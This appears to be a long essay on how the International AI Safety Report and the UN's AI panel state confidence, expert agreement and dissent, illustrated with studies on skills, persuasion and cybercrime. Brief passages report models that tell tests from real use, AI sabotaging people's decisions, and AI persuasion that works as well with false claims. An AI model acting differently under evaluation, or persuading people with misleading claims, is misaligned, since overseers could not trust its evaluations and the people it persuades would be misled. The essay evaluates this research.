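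*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin, 2026) describes a much smaller trial in which about 50 software developers had to learn an unfamiliar programming library. Those who could use an AI assistant scored about 17 percentage points lower on a quiz afterwards.

Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors instead of learners. Doctors at four Polish centres had begun using AI to help spot bowel growths that can turn into cancer. In examinations without AI, they found such growths in 28.4% of patients before AI was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so a change in the patients or in the doctors' workload could explain part of the drop.

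The GRADE rating depends heavily on the question. If the question is whether secondary school students who practise mathematics with an unrestricted chatbot later do worse without it, the Turkish trial starts at high certainty. A reviewer might lower it one level to moderate because the result of a single trial in one setting may not hold elsewhere. If the question is whether everyday reliance on AI weakens critical thinking in adults, the trial drops two levels to low for very serious indirectness, because it studied different people and a different outcome. Gerlich's survey measures the right outcome, but it starts at low and would probably fall to very low for risk of bias.

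Judges using the IPCC's scale would run into the same problem. One who treats mathematics, programming and medical examinations as examples of the same thing has several lines of evidence that agree, which would justify "medium evidence", while one who accepts only evidence about critical thinking itself has little besides a survey and would say "limited". Both could have medium confidence in a claim closer to what the studies measured, that people who rely on AI while they practise or work can become less able to do the task without it.

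Neither version supports a claim about lasting harm. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that little research follows users over long periods, and that short-term adjustments are hard to tell from persistent changes. The students in Türkiye might have caught up within weeks.

### How readers misunderstand probability words

In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2009), David Budescu, Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por tested how well people understand the IPCC's likelihood terms. They gave more than 200 volunteers sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report and asked what probability each sentence conveyed. Some saw only the words, some could also consult the IPCC's table of definitions, and others saw the numerical range in the sentence itself.

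People read the terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC meant, taking "very likely" as less probable than intended and "very unlikely" as more probable. Their answers differed from the IPCC's meaning even when they had the table of official definitions in front of them. Including the numbers in the sentence brought their answers closer to the intended meaning.

In *The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements Around the World*, Budescu and colleagues (2014) repeated the experiment with 25 samples of people in 24 countries and 17 languages. The pattern was much the same, and including numbers in the text again helped, so the problem isn't limited to one language or to American readers.

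Mastrandrea and colleagues also note evidence that people interpret a probability word differently depending on how bad the outcome sounds. The Report covers both routine scams and the loss of human control over AI, so the same reader might interpret "unlikely" differently in two of its chapters.

Even a reader who knows how a term is defined may not get enough information from it. In the earlier illustration of the evidence dilemma, the more effective measure was worth taking now if the probability of harm exceeded about 3%. "Unlikely" covers everything from 0 to 33%, so a minister would not know whether the probability was above or below that threshold. "Very unlikely" has the same problem. Of the three terms, only "exceptionally unlikely", which means 1% or less, would place the probability clearly below the threshold.

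The Report also uses probability words, but doesn't define them. Its executive summary says that general-purpose AI "will likely automate a wide range of cognitive tasks". A climate scientist would take "likely" to mean a probability of at least 66%, while another reader might take it to mean slightly better than even, and the sentence doesn't show which is intended. If readers misunderstand probability words even when they are officially defined, leaving them undefined probably doesn't help.

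These experiments have limits as evidence about the Report. Budescu and his co-authors tested members of the public, while the Report's main readers are officials and their advisers, who may read more carefully. They also tested probability words, so their results don't show how people interpret "limited evidence" or GRADE's "low certainty", the terms the Report would need most.

### Would a formal scale suit the Report?

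The best reason to adopt a scale is that writers would have to say exactly which finding they are grading. The 2026 Report says in its introduction that there is now "robust empirical evidence" of harms from AI-generated media, but says in its executive summary that systematic data on how common and severe these harms are "remains limited". Both statements are reasonable, since there can be strong evidence that a harm occurs without good data on its extent. But a reader who sees only the introduction could think that researchers have measured the problem well. An IPCC author would have to write two findings and rate each of them.

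A scale would also make editions easier to compare. If a finding moved from medium to high confidence from one year to the next, readers would know that the writers had become surer of it. Without fixed terms, readers have to guess whether a change in wording reflects new evidence or a different writer's word choice.

It would also help with claims that depend on other claims. The Report says that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, and that this could let dangerous capabilities go undetected. Mastrandrea and colleagues advise grading a cause and its effect separately. The evidence that models recognise tests might be medium or better, while the evidence that a dangerous capability has gone undetected might be limited. A single grade for the whole sentence would hide this difference.

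The objections are serious, but they don't apply equally to all parts of the scales. One objection is that evidence about AI changes quickly. The 2026 Report covers research published before December 2025, so even its newest evidence was about two months old when it came out. Grades can go out of date, but so can any sentence, and a dated grade is easy to revise in a Key Update. The pace of change is a better argument against an elaborate grading procedure than against grading itself. Rating every finding carefully takes time that a team on an annual schedule may not have, and the work would be wasted on findings that a new model overturns within months.

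The shortage of trials is mainly a problem for GRADE. Researchers can randomise students to different tutoring tools, but they cannot randomise countries to different levels of AI adoption or ethically run a trial that lets participants carry out a real biological attack. Most of the Report's findings would therefore start with a "low" rating and stay there. With nearly every finding rated the same, the scale would do little to distinguish strong findings from weak ones. Officials could also mistake a low rating of the evidence for a low level of risk.

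GRADE also suits only questions about the effect of one thing on another, and many of the Report's claims are of a different kind. For example, the Report describes a competition in which an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. The important question is whether the competition resembled real attacks. GRADE reviewers could treat any mismatch as indirectness, but GRADE's starting levels for trials and observational studies would not help them rate the result.

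Critics of formal scales also worry about false precision. This objection is strongest against likelihood terms. Without past data on loss of control, calling it "unlikely" would make a guess look like a measurement. The objection is much weaker against "limited evidence, low agreement", because writers can use that rating without claiming more than they know. The IPCC already lets its authors report only evidence and agreement when they understand a process poorly.

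Agreement may be the hardest part to rate fairly. The Report's writers can count studies, but they would need to find out what qualified experts think. Their panel of advisers is one possible sample, though a small group chosen partly by governments may not represent the field. A short anonymous poll of the advisers and reviewers on each key finding would take little effort, and it would let them record their views before the group settled on one.

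On balance, the Report would gain most from adopting the simplest part of the IPCC's system, a pair of ratings for evidence and agreement. The executive summary could give both ratings for each finding, and the chapter could explain them in a few sentences. The Report could leave out the level of confidence where there was no good basis for one, and give probabilities as numbers in the few places where forecasters have estimated them. Judges would still disagree about some ratings, as they would about early-career employment, but readers could see what they disagreed about.

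### How the UN's AI panel states confidence

Bengio also co-chairs the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, with the journalist Maria Ressa. The panel has a mandate to document scientific evidence, consensus and disagreement, but its preliminary report, released on 1 July 2026, has no confidence scale, no defined probability words and no ratings of evidence or agreement for individual findings.

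The panel also expresses its confidence through a general disclaimer that the report represents "a broad consensus among its members" and that no member has to endorse every point. The members describe their agreement as "broad, but not unilateral", presumably meaning "not unanimous". Readers can't tell which points were disputed or how many members objected.

The other is a list of subjects on which the panel "cannot yet draw confident scientific conclusions". The seven examples are productivity, the labour market, chemical and biological misuse by non-state actors, the environment, the AI supply chain, the effectiveness of governance, and AI's effects on individuals and societies. The list is useful and in places quite specific. On productivity, for instance, the panel explains that researchers measure savings on existing tasks better than they measure AI's contribution to new goods and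 services. But the list has only two grades, since a subject is either on it or not.

On the two claims graded above, the panel and the Report's writers chose different wording:

| Subject | Bengio and colleagues | Independent International Scientific Panel on AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overall employment | "Early evidence shows no effect" | Research "does not allow a clear conclusion" about the shape of labour-market effects |
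| Early-career workers | "some signs of declining demand" | "roughly 15% relative employment declines" in the United States |
| Critical thinking | Reliance on AI "can weaken" it | AI "can undermine" it when it replaces mental effort |

The panel sounds less sure about the labour market as a whole but more definite about young workers, for whom it gives a number without a hedge such as "signs". A reader can't tell from either text whether these differences come from a different view of the evidence or just a different writer.

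The lack of ratings also makes it easier for the panel's own statements to be inconsistent. In its list of gaps, the panel says that the path from individual use of AI to "epistemic erosion", a society's declining ability to tell truth from falsehood, remains poorly understood. Earlier in the report, it says without qualification that AI-assisted disinformation is undermining a trustworthy information ecosystem. In one place, it refers to documented cases of elections "heavily influenced" by AI-generated deepfakes. In a later passage on elections, it is much more careful, saying that some experts see AI-enabled interference in recent cases and others contest that description. If the writers had been required to rate each statement, they would probably have noticed the mismatch.

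Haste may explain some of this. According to a United Nations transcript, a speaker at the launch said that the members had written the report together in about a month and a half. They had first met only in March. The report also contains small slips. The main text says that roughly 60% of American employment in 2018 was in jobs that did not exist in 1940, but the executive summary says "over" 60%, changes 1940 to 1945, and omits that the figure is for the United States.

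The public statements about the report used different wording again. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes Bengio as saying that science "currently cannot guarantee" that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. This would be true whether the chance of catastrophe was 1 in 10 or 1 in 10,000, so it does not indicate how likely catastrophe is, although a worried reader could easily take it as a claim about likelihood.

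The panel could still adopt a scale. Its next annual report will inform a meeting of governments in May 2027, according to the UN's page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, which gives the members more time than they had for the first report.

If both series start to grade their findings, two matching grades may not be independent opinions. The panel cites the 2026 Report for several of its statements, including its account of the evidence dilemma. Besides Bengio, at least two panel members, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were Senior Advisers to the Report. When the same statement appears in both, readers may want to check whether the panel had a source other than the Report.

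## How the Report separates agreement from dispute

The Report doesn't rate agreement among experts, so readers have to infer from its wording how far experts accept a claim. In its rules of February 2024, the UK government told the writers to state clearly where experts agree, and to acknowledge "where and why" the wider expert community disagrees. Bengio's team wrote the interim version and the 2025 Report under these rules. In practice, the writers often note that experts disagree but don't explain why.

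### Four ways of marking agreement

Many findings are flat statements that don't mention experts, a form that suits facts anyone can check. For example, Bengio and colleagues write that criminal groups and state-associated attackers are using general-purpose AI. The 2025 Report likewise states that AI can produce computer programs and photorealistic images.

Flat statements suit judgments less well. In their 2026 executive summary, Bengio and colleagues write that current systems "lack the capabilities" to pose a risk of loss of control. Elsewhere they explain that it is difficult to prove with high confidence that a system cannot perform a dangerous task, because its performance depends heavily on the test examples and the prompt. Nearly all experts may have agreed with their judgment in early 2026, but readers can't tell from the flat statement whether anyone objected.

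The Report sometimes claims a consensus outright. In the 2026 edition, "Most experts agree" introduces two lists of five tasks, one that general-purpose AI can do and one that it cannot. For example, systems could write code for narrow tasks but could not independently carry out projects lasting several days. The section around the lists cites many tests of AI systems but no poll of experts, so "most" could mean 55% or 95%. Another claim of consensus is the high-level agreement that Bengio reported in 2025 on judging open models by their marginal risk.

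A third form is to note a lack of consensus without describing opposing sides. For example, the Report says there is "little expert consensus" on how common AI-enabled extortion and sabotage are. The problem is mainly missing data, since victims are often too embarrassed or afraid to report what happened. A minister should respond to missing data by collecting better statistics, whereas a disagreement among experts would require weighing their arguments.

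The Report can also set out the opposing views. In the interim version, Bengio writes that some experts think a slowdown in AI progress is "by far most likely", while others think that extremely rapid progress is "possible or likely". These groups overlap, because someone who gives a slowdown a 90% chance could still consider extremely rapid progress possible.

The table shows how much the writers tell readers about the people behind each view.

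| Subject and edition | Wording | Who holds the view | How many | Sources for the opinions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loss of control today, 2026 | flat statement | not stated | not stated | none in the summary |
| Current abilities, 2026 | "Most experts agree" | not stated | "most" | none |
| Future progress, 2024 | "Some experts", "other experts" | not stated | not stated | none in the summary |
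| Future of jobs, 2026 | "Economists disagree" | economists | not stated | none in the summary |
| Spread of AI in the economy, 2026 | "experts disagree" | not stated | not stated | one for each side |
| AI speeding up AI research, 2026 | "Experts disagree" | two types of forecaster | not stated | one pilot study |
| Abstract reasoning test, 2025 | "many experts, including myself" | Bengio | "many" | none |

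Only the last row names anyone, and in it Bengio admits a mistake. He and many others had thought the test was too hard for AI until OpenAI's o3 did well on it.

The Report gives numbers for only one dispute, the one about AI research. In a pilot study, forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it made in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among experts in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters, who are skilled generalists.

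These figures are probabilities, not the sizes of two camps. They also don't show how much the members of each group disagreed. The median of 11 forecasts would be 20% if all 11 were 20%, but also if five were 1%, one was 20% and five were 90%. Saying "experts disagree" on this question may also give the wrong impression, because the median forecaster in each group thought the acceleration was unlikely.

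Estimates rose to 18% for a scenario in which AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects. These were presumably the superforecasters' estimates, since the AI specialists had started at 20%. This suggests that the superforecasters disagreed with the specialists partly because they doubted that AI would become that capable.

### Three kinds of dispute

Experts may disagree about the facts, about what the facts imply for the future, or about what matters. The Report's phrase "experts disagree" could refer to any of these, although they call for different responses.

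One factual dispute is whether AI abilities really appear suddenly. Models have shown sharp jumps at some tasks, such as adding large numbers. Bengio and colleagues cite four works on the disagreement about how unpredictable such jumps are, but don't explain the positions. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), which Bengio and colleagues cite in the interim version, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argue that many apparent jumps result from how researchers score the tests.

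Suppose a test gives credit for a ten-digit answer only if every digit is correct. A model that gets each digit right 80% of the time, with independent errors, gets the whole answer right about 11% of the time (0.8 to the power of 10). At 99% per digit, it succeeds about 90% of the time. Steady improvement on individual digits can therefore produce a sudden jump in the test score. Researchers can check for this effect by giving partial credit for the same answers, so better measurement could settle much of the dispute.

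Disputes about the future are harder to settle because the decisive evidence doesn't exist yet. Economists who accept the same employment figures for 2025 can still disagree about 2030. They can make progress by finding an earlier event on which their forecasts differ, but they may have to wait years for the answer.

No study can fully resolve a dispute about values. Bengio and colleagues write that open-weight models, which anyone can download, bring significant research and commercial benefits, especially to people with few resources. They also write that developers can't recall these models and that users can remove their safeguards more easily than those of other models. Two officials could agree on all the benefits and risks of such a model and still disagree about whether the benefits justify the risks.

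### Disagreement about harmful manipulation

Agreement is hard to separate from dispute on manipulation because researchers disagree about how to define it. The International AI Safety Report describes manipulation as influencing people to achieve a goal without their full awareness or understanding. Rational persuasion, by contrast, uses honest and rational arguments, so that people authentically endorse their new beliefs. The Report acknowledges the disagreement over how to separate harmful manipulation from legitimate influence and cites four works on it, but doesn't say which position each one takes.

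The definition determines which experiments count as evidence. Researchers typically ask people how far they agree with a statement, show them AI-generated text or let them talk to a chatbot, and then ask again. This measures whether people changed their minds, but not whether the AI system used fair means.

In one study of 2,190 people, short conversations with an AI system reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 16.5 percentage points. In one transcript, a participant doubts that burning jet fuel could have melted the steel in the World Trade Center, and the system replies that steel loses about half its strength at 650°C, well below its melting point. This argument is honest, so it looks like rational persuasion. A second study, which tested whether AI could sabotage people's decisions, comes closer to harmful manipulation. The error rate of its 108 participants rose by 40 percentage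 points, but the study didn't compare the AI with human saboteurs, who might have done just as well.

Experts could therefore agree that AI changes people's beliefs in experiments but disagree about how much of this is manipulation. The International AI Safety Report nevertheless states in its executive summary that real-world use of AI for manipulation is "documented but not yet widespread". Whether such use is widespread depends on what counts as manipulation, although the sentence reads as a plain statement of fact.

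Suppose two researchers read the same 1,000 conversations between customers and a sales chatbot. In 50 of them, the chatbot lies. In another 250, it says only true things but exploits the customer's loneliness. A researcher who counts only lies as manipulation will report it in 5% of conversations, while one who also counts emotional pressure will report it in 30%.

This dispute is partly about what matters. According to Bengio and colleagues, many ethicists consider manipulation harmful in itself because manipulated people are not in control of their own behaviour. Someone who holds that view has a reason to count the 250 conversations even if every customer was happy with the purchase, but someone who cares only about bad outcomes may not. Further research could show how often trained readers agree about a given conversation, but not which conversations ought to count.

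Researchers also disagree about how much AI-generated content will influence people in the future. It may become more persuasive as systems improve and people come to depend on them, but some theoretical work and simulations suggest that the cost of distributing content and the difficulty of persuading anyone will limit its effects. Researchers could still disagree about this even if they all adopted the same definition.

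### Disagreement about how fast AI will spread

The dispute about how fast AI will spread through the economy fits the three categories better. Both sides can accept that coding assistants became widespread among software developers within one to four years of release, and that in healthcare, systems that match human diagnosis in research settings often need another three to five years for regulatory approval, integration and training.

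Experts disagree about whether AI adoption will speed up. Some expect it to, as organisations see productivity gains and competitive advantages. Others argue that organisations and regulators need years to adapt, however good the technology is. In this case, Bengio and colleagues do explain why experts disagree, but they cite only one source for each side, so the reader can't tell whether the field is evenly split or one view is rare.

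The delay in healthcare would be a useful test of the two views. The second view would look much weaker if the delay fell to a year for new diagnostic systems, and the first would look much weaker if it stayed at three to five years while the systems became far more accurate.

Part of the disagreement may come from measuring different things. At least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, so adoption is already rapid by that measure. But the Report also says that many enterprises struggle to adopt AI successfully. An economist interested in productivity may reasonably care more about enterprise adoption than about the number of users.

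### What agreement among contributors shows

Agreement among the Report's contributors would be a good guide to agreement in the field only if the contributors were representative of it. Under the 2024 rules, the Chair appointed the writers and Senior Advisers from a range of backgrounds, and governments nominated the panel. This is a sensible way to find varied expertise, but it doesn't produce a representative sample.

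For example, Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, a Senior Adviser, have both warned that AI could threaten humanity's existence. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them, has called such concerns "complete B.S." and is not among the listed contributors. The contributors do include sceptics such as Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, but readers can't estimate from the list how many AI researchers side with Hinton or with LeCun.

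The contributors also claim only limited agreement among themselves. The 2026 introduction says that they "differ on some points" but share the belief that constructive and transparent scientific discussion is needed, which concerns how to discuss AI rather than what has been found about it. The writers also report "a high degree of convergence" on the core findings, a phrase that could mean anything from a clear majority to near unanimity.

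In 2024 and 2025, the disclaimer said that the text "does not represent" the views of its contributors, including the Chair. This was odd, because the rules gave the Chair, Bengio, the final decision on the wording. The 2026 version says "does not necessarily represent", which is more accurate but doesn't tell readers which contributors agree with which claims.

Some descriptions of the 2026 Report make the agreement sound broader than it is. The Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report describes the Report as "backed by" the Expert Advisory Panel, although the panel provided only technical feedback. The Report's introduction also includes the panel in the "writing team".

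### Recorded dissent

Under the 2024 rules, if the Chair and the secretariat could not bring the panel to a consensus, members could ask for their views to appear in footnotes or an appendix. The interim version has a page headed "Differing views" with two notes, both from Ireland's nominee, Ciarán Seoighe of Science Foundation Ireland.

Seoighe thought the tone was "excessively negative". The report says that the future of AI is not predetermined, but he worried that readers might still conclude that the outlook was bleak whatever anyone did, which could undermine its impact on policymakers. In his second note, he asked for future editions to cover AI's effects on education, democracy and the information ecosystem, along with possible regulation. He also wanted them to discuss assessing the human rights implications of AI systems before development or deployment, and called the lack of such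 discussion a significant omission.

Neither note disputes a particular finding. Seoighe objected to the emphasis and scope, so his dissent was mostly about which issues matter. The series has since moved further from what he wanted on human rights, because the narrower 2026 Report leaves such questions to other assessments.

Seoighe was one of 32 panel members, but the other 31 didn't necessarily agree with everything. Some may have settled their objections in meetings, and a government's nominee may be reluctant to dissent in public. The rules also gave only panel members the right to record dissent, not writers or Senior Advisers who lost an argument.

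Neither the 2025 nor the 2026 Report lists a "Differing views" section in its contents. According to the UK government (2025), the 2025 Report followed the agreed principles and procedures, so its panel members could presumably still record dissent. The 2024 procedures covered only the first report's two versions, and the 2026 Report's description of its process doesn't mention recorded dissent. The absence of this section would be much easier to interpret if the Reports stated whether panel members could record dissent and whether any did.

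### The absence of the United States

The United States had a nominee on the panel for the 2025 Report, Saif M. Khan of the Department of Commerce. In July 2025, the list of Bengio's panel members still included Abby Warren, an American lawyer at the same department. The 2026 list includes no Americans.

Bengio confirmed that the United States had declined to sign the final version of the 2026 Report, though he said it had given feedback on earlier drafts. The US government has not publicly explained its decision, and the Department of Commerce did not respond when a journalist asked about it.

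American policy had already moved away from the language of AI safety. According to the German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?*, Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit in February 2025 that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. In June, the Department of Commerce dropped the word "safety" from the name of its AI Safety Institute, which became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The United States also left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization in January 2026. A general retreat from international bodies is therefore a plausible explanation, but an objection to the text is also possible. The change of policy didn't immediately end American participation, since Warren was still on the list a month after the institute was renamed.

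The absence of a US government nominee weakens the Report's claim to international support, especially because many leading AI developers are American. But it has little bearing on whether the findings are right. The governments that did nominate someone haven't endorsed the findings either, and many American researchers and companies helped to write or review the Report.

### What surveys could add

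A survey can state what percentage "most experts" means and how the researchers chose the respondents. If 60 of 100 randomly chosen experts accepted a claim, the share in the whole group would probably be between about 50% and 70%. A poll of the Report's contributors would be cheaper, but it would measure only their opinions.

Who counts as an expert can change a survey's result. In the pilot study on AI research, the specialists' median was two and a half times the superforecasters'. Specialists know the technology better, while superforecasters have a record of accurate forecasts in other fields. People who choose to study AI's future may already expect AI to change quickly. A survey can report the two groups separately, but that doesn't show which one to trust.

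Surveys are also more useful for some disputes than for others. Bengio and colleagues cite a median forecast from the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys forecasters, that AI will use 7.4% of US electricity by the end of 2030. The question is clear, and the actual figure will eventually show how good the forecast was. Asking whether AI manipulation is widespread would be much less useful, because people could give different answers only because they define "manipulation" differently.

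Even a unanimous survey of experts would not prove a claim is true. If researchers had polled experts about the abstract reasoning test shortly before o3's results came out, many would have said it was out of reach for AI.

### Too little dissent or too much?

Critics could object that the Report smooths over dissent. In the 2025 Report, 96 contributors acknowledged that they disagreed on major questions, but the passage doesn't identify the questions or give the number of people on each side. Even Seoighe's notes in the interim version come after the conclusion, where a busy minister would probably miss them.

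The writers could reply that their job is to describe disputes in the research, not among themselves, and that the chapters do this. They could add that contributors, especially government officials, may speak more freely if the text doesn't attach names to opinions. This is a good reason not to name people, but it doesn't justify leaving out how many people disagreed, or about what.

The opposite objection is that the Report gives fringe views equal standing. For example, the passage on how fast AI will spread gives the two sides about the same space and one source each. If 95% of economists held one of the views, readers would get a badly mistaken idea of the field.

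Excluding unpopular views would also be risky. An edition that dismissed the possibility of rapid progress on abstract reasoning would have looked wrong within weeks, when o3's results came out. But the space a view gets should still depend mainly on the evidence for it, and one mistake by the majority doesn't mean that every minority view deserves half the space. The Report could include a well-supported minority view while still saying that few experts hold it.

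## Harms already documented or measured

Victims' financial losses are direct evidence that criminals use AI to defraud people. For other risks in the Report, the best evidence is an experiment in which nobody was harmed, and for some there is little more than an argument about what future systems might do. A government would respond differently in each case, so readers need to know which kind of evidence supports each risk.

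### Three statuses for eight risks

This reference uses three terms:

- **Demonstrated risk:** someone has documented the harm in the world.
- **Measured risk:** researchers have quantified a relevant capability or effect, whether or not harm has followed.
- **Speculative risk:** the case for concern rests mainly on theory, modelling or extrapolation. The term is not a criticism, because anyone who plans for an event that has never happened has to rely on such methods.

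Bengio and colleagues count cybersecurity vulnerabilities and harms from AI-generated media among the risks that now have robust empirical evidence. The evidence for other risks comes from modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theoretical analysis.

This division groups laboratory studies with theory, although a controlled experiment can be good evidence of what an AI system can do. "Measured risk" is a separate category because a trial with thousands of participants produces a number that another team can check and a thought experiment does not, even though both may leave it unclear whether harm will occur outside the laboratory.

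The table places the eight risks of the 2026 Report, with the wording that supports each placing.

| Risk | Status | Grounds in the 2026 Report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI-generated content and crime | Demonstrated, but nobody knows how common it is | Occurrence is "well-documented"; data on prevalence and severity "remains limited" |
| Influence and manipulation | Measured in experiments; demonstrated in some cases; mass effects speculative | Real-world use is "documented but not yet widespread" |
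| Cyberattacks | Demonstrated use; measured capability | "strong evidence" that attackers use AI; effect on overall scale and severity "remains uncertain" |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Measured capability; speculative harm | Systems "match or exceed expert performance on many benchmarks"; "substantial uncertainty remains" about real risk |
| Reliability | Demonstrated and measured | Failures "have already caused real-world harm" |
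| Loss of control | Speculative; some relevant capabilities measured | "hypothesised scenarios"; "early signs of relevant capabilities" |
| Labour market | Measured, with mixed results; large job losses speculative | "mixed employment effects"; economists "disagree on the magnitude of future impacts" |
| Human autonomy | Measured in early studies; lasting harm speculative | Evidence on AI companions is "early-stage and mixed"; "a lack of long-term evidence" |

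Most of the risks have more than one status because each covers several claims. Unreliable AI, for example, has already caused a demonstrated harm, since lawyers have filed briefs citing court cases that an AI system made up. In one study, models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions, which is a measurement. Some researchers also worry that many AI agents built on the same model could all fail at once, but Bengio and colleagues found little empirical evidence of this in deployed systems.

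Some of the report's classifications are debatable, such as not counting the risk to autonomy as demonstrated. A few people have taken their own lives after long exchanges with chatbots, but investigations were still under way when Bengio and colleagues wrote, and AI had not yet been shown to have caused the deaths.

The statuses also don't rank the risks by importance, since a demonstrated harm may be rare or minor and a speculative one could be catastrophic. Bengio and colleagues similarly write that inclusion in their chapter "does not necessarily imply a risk is likely, severe, or requires policy action".

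### Why incident counts don't give a rate

Executives have authorised transfers of millions to fraudsters who used AI to impersonate someone, and ordinary people have sent money to callers who used it to sound like a relative. These cases show that criminals use AI-generated content, but not how often.

The International AI Safety Report includes a chart from an OECD database of AI incidents, in which monthly reports involving AI-generated content have risen significantly since 2021. The chart can't be used to calculate a crime rate, because the database provides neither the number of crimes in a period nor the number of people or opportunities to divide it by.

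If a database records 100 cases one year and 300 the next, crime may have risen, stayed the same or fallen, depending on what share of crimes reached the database each year. Suppose the share was 1% in the first year, so there were 10,000 crimes. If it was still 1% in the second year, crime tripled to 30,000. If it rose to 3%, there were 10,000 crimes again, and if it rose to 5%, crime fell to 6,000.

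The share could easily change if journalists took more interest in deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio) or if the police opened a new reporting channel.

Even victims who are willing to come forward can't report an AI incident unless they realise that AI was involved. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, listeners mistook AI voice clones for the real speaker 80% of the time. As fakes improve, a smaller share of victims will recognise them, so the number of reported AI incidents could fall while crimes that use AI become more common.

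A survey can support a rough estimate of prevalence, which a list of incidents cannot, because it starts from a known number of people. In a survey of more than 16,000 people in 10 countries, 2.2% said that someone had generated intimate images of them without their consent. The true share could be higher, because some victims never find out, or lower, because some people may wrongly suspect it happened to them.

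Other percentages in the same section are less informative than they look. One study estimated that 96% of deepfake videos online are pornographic, but that figure doesn't show how many such videos exist. Another found that 15% of UK adults had seen deepfake pornographic images, but that doesn't show how many people have been victims.

Documented cases show how serious the harm from fake intimate images is, so a government can outlaw them without knowing how often the abuse occurs. It does need that rate to find out whether the law works, because reports could go up even as the abuse declines if the government opens a helpline at the same time. For fraud, it would also need to know how many of the scammers would have succeeded without AI, which a list of AI incidents doesn't show.

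### Persuasion inside and outside the laboratory

Researchers have good measurements of how AI can manipulate people in experiments but know little about the effects of AI manipulation in the real world.

Bengio and colleagues summarise seven experiments, with between 108 and 76,977 participants. Only three of them compared AI with people:

- 8,221 people took part in a study of political propaganda. AI-written text raised agreement by 21.2 percentage points, compared with 23 points for real covert propaganda written by humans.
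- 25,982 people took part in a study of policy issues. AI-written text shifted opinions by 9 points and human-written text by 8.
- 1,242 people answered trivia questions and then discussed them. AI changed their beliefs about the correct answer by 17 points, compared with 9 for human partners.

AI did about as well as people in both studies of written text. It had a clear advantage only in the trivia study, which used conversations. People rarely care much about a trivia answer, so that result may not carry over to politics.

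In June 2026, after the Report came out, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues published *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which tested AI against much stronger opponents. They analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it by text message with an AI system or a human. A control group chatted about something unrelated to politics.

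The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They raised agreement by 8.3 points more than the control chat did, and the AI systems raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The AI systems also beat 19 professional canvassers by 5.9 points.

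The researchers then tested whether AI could change what people do with their money. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control chat, talking to a canvasser raised the average gift by 6.6 pence, and talking to AI raised it by 21.3 pence. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the same charity for seven years.

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute AI's advantage mainly to the volume of information it can deliver. The AI systems replied almost instantly and averaged 294 words per reply, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI systems to roughly human length and speed, they did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. This is good evidence that volume matters, but the restriction changed the length, speed and number of factual claims at once, so the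 result doesn't show which matters most.

The findings on accuracy are more worrying. Across the groups of persuaders, the total number of factual claims, true or false, predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims. Participants were barely more likely to feel their partner had lied when more of the claims were false. An AI system that misleads people might therefore persuade them about as well as an honest one. This makes the study relevant to manipulation, even though many of its conversations were probably ordinary persuasion and a gift to charity is not a harm.

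Most of the effect on opinions didn't last. In September 2026, the researchers contacted participants again, five to ten months after their conversations about policy. Among the 2,782 who replied, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the fundraising experiment, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

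There is little evidence of harm outside experiments. AI companies that investigated influence operations on their systems found little sign that people widely shared the content, according to Bengio and colleagues. Only about 1% of the content that social media users or platforms flag as misleading is classed as AI-generated. Both findings could understate the problem, because people may believe content they don't share and AI-written text is hard to recognise. In one study, people mistook it for human writing 77% of the time.

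Bengio and colleagues offer two reasons, besides the cost of reaching an audience, why AI might persuade less in ordinary life. People have more to lose from changing their minds about something that affects them, and they hear competing views. Hackenburg and colleagues add that the conversations in their study lasted a median of 14 minutes, which is hard to achieve with people who aren't paid to take part.

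A campaign's effect on average opinion depends on how many people it reaches. As a rough example, if a campaign targets a million people and 1% of them have such a conversation, it reaches 10,000 people. If their opinions move by 12.9 points, average opinion among the million moves by about 0.13 points. If the effect then fades as it did in the study, about 0.02 points remain several months later.

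The argument about reach is much weaker for a company that runs a popular chatbot. Hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week, so the company doesn't have to pay to find an audience and could raise the same subject many times. No one has shown that a company has shifted public opinion this way, but the laboratory results make it a more serious possibility than the record of failed influence operations suggests.

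There may also be little evidence of real-world effects because they are hard to study. Researchers can't ethically try to deceive voters during an election, for example. One study of a less sensitive subject estimated that complaints written with AI were 9 percentage points more likely to win compensation, though few people would call this influence manipulation.

### Whether AI has increased cyberattacks

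Bengio and colleagues write that there is "strong evidence" that criminal groups and state-sponsored attackers use AI, but that it is uncertain whether AI has increased the overall scale and severity of attacks. Both statements can be true because they need different kinds of evidence.

Investigators can show that attackers use AI by catching just some of them doing it. AI companies can see suspicious activity on their own services, and security firms can find AI-written code in attacks or AI tools for sale on criminal markets. It is harder to show that AI has increased the number of attacks, because nobody can observe how many there would have been without it.

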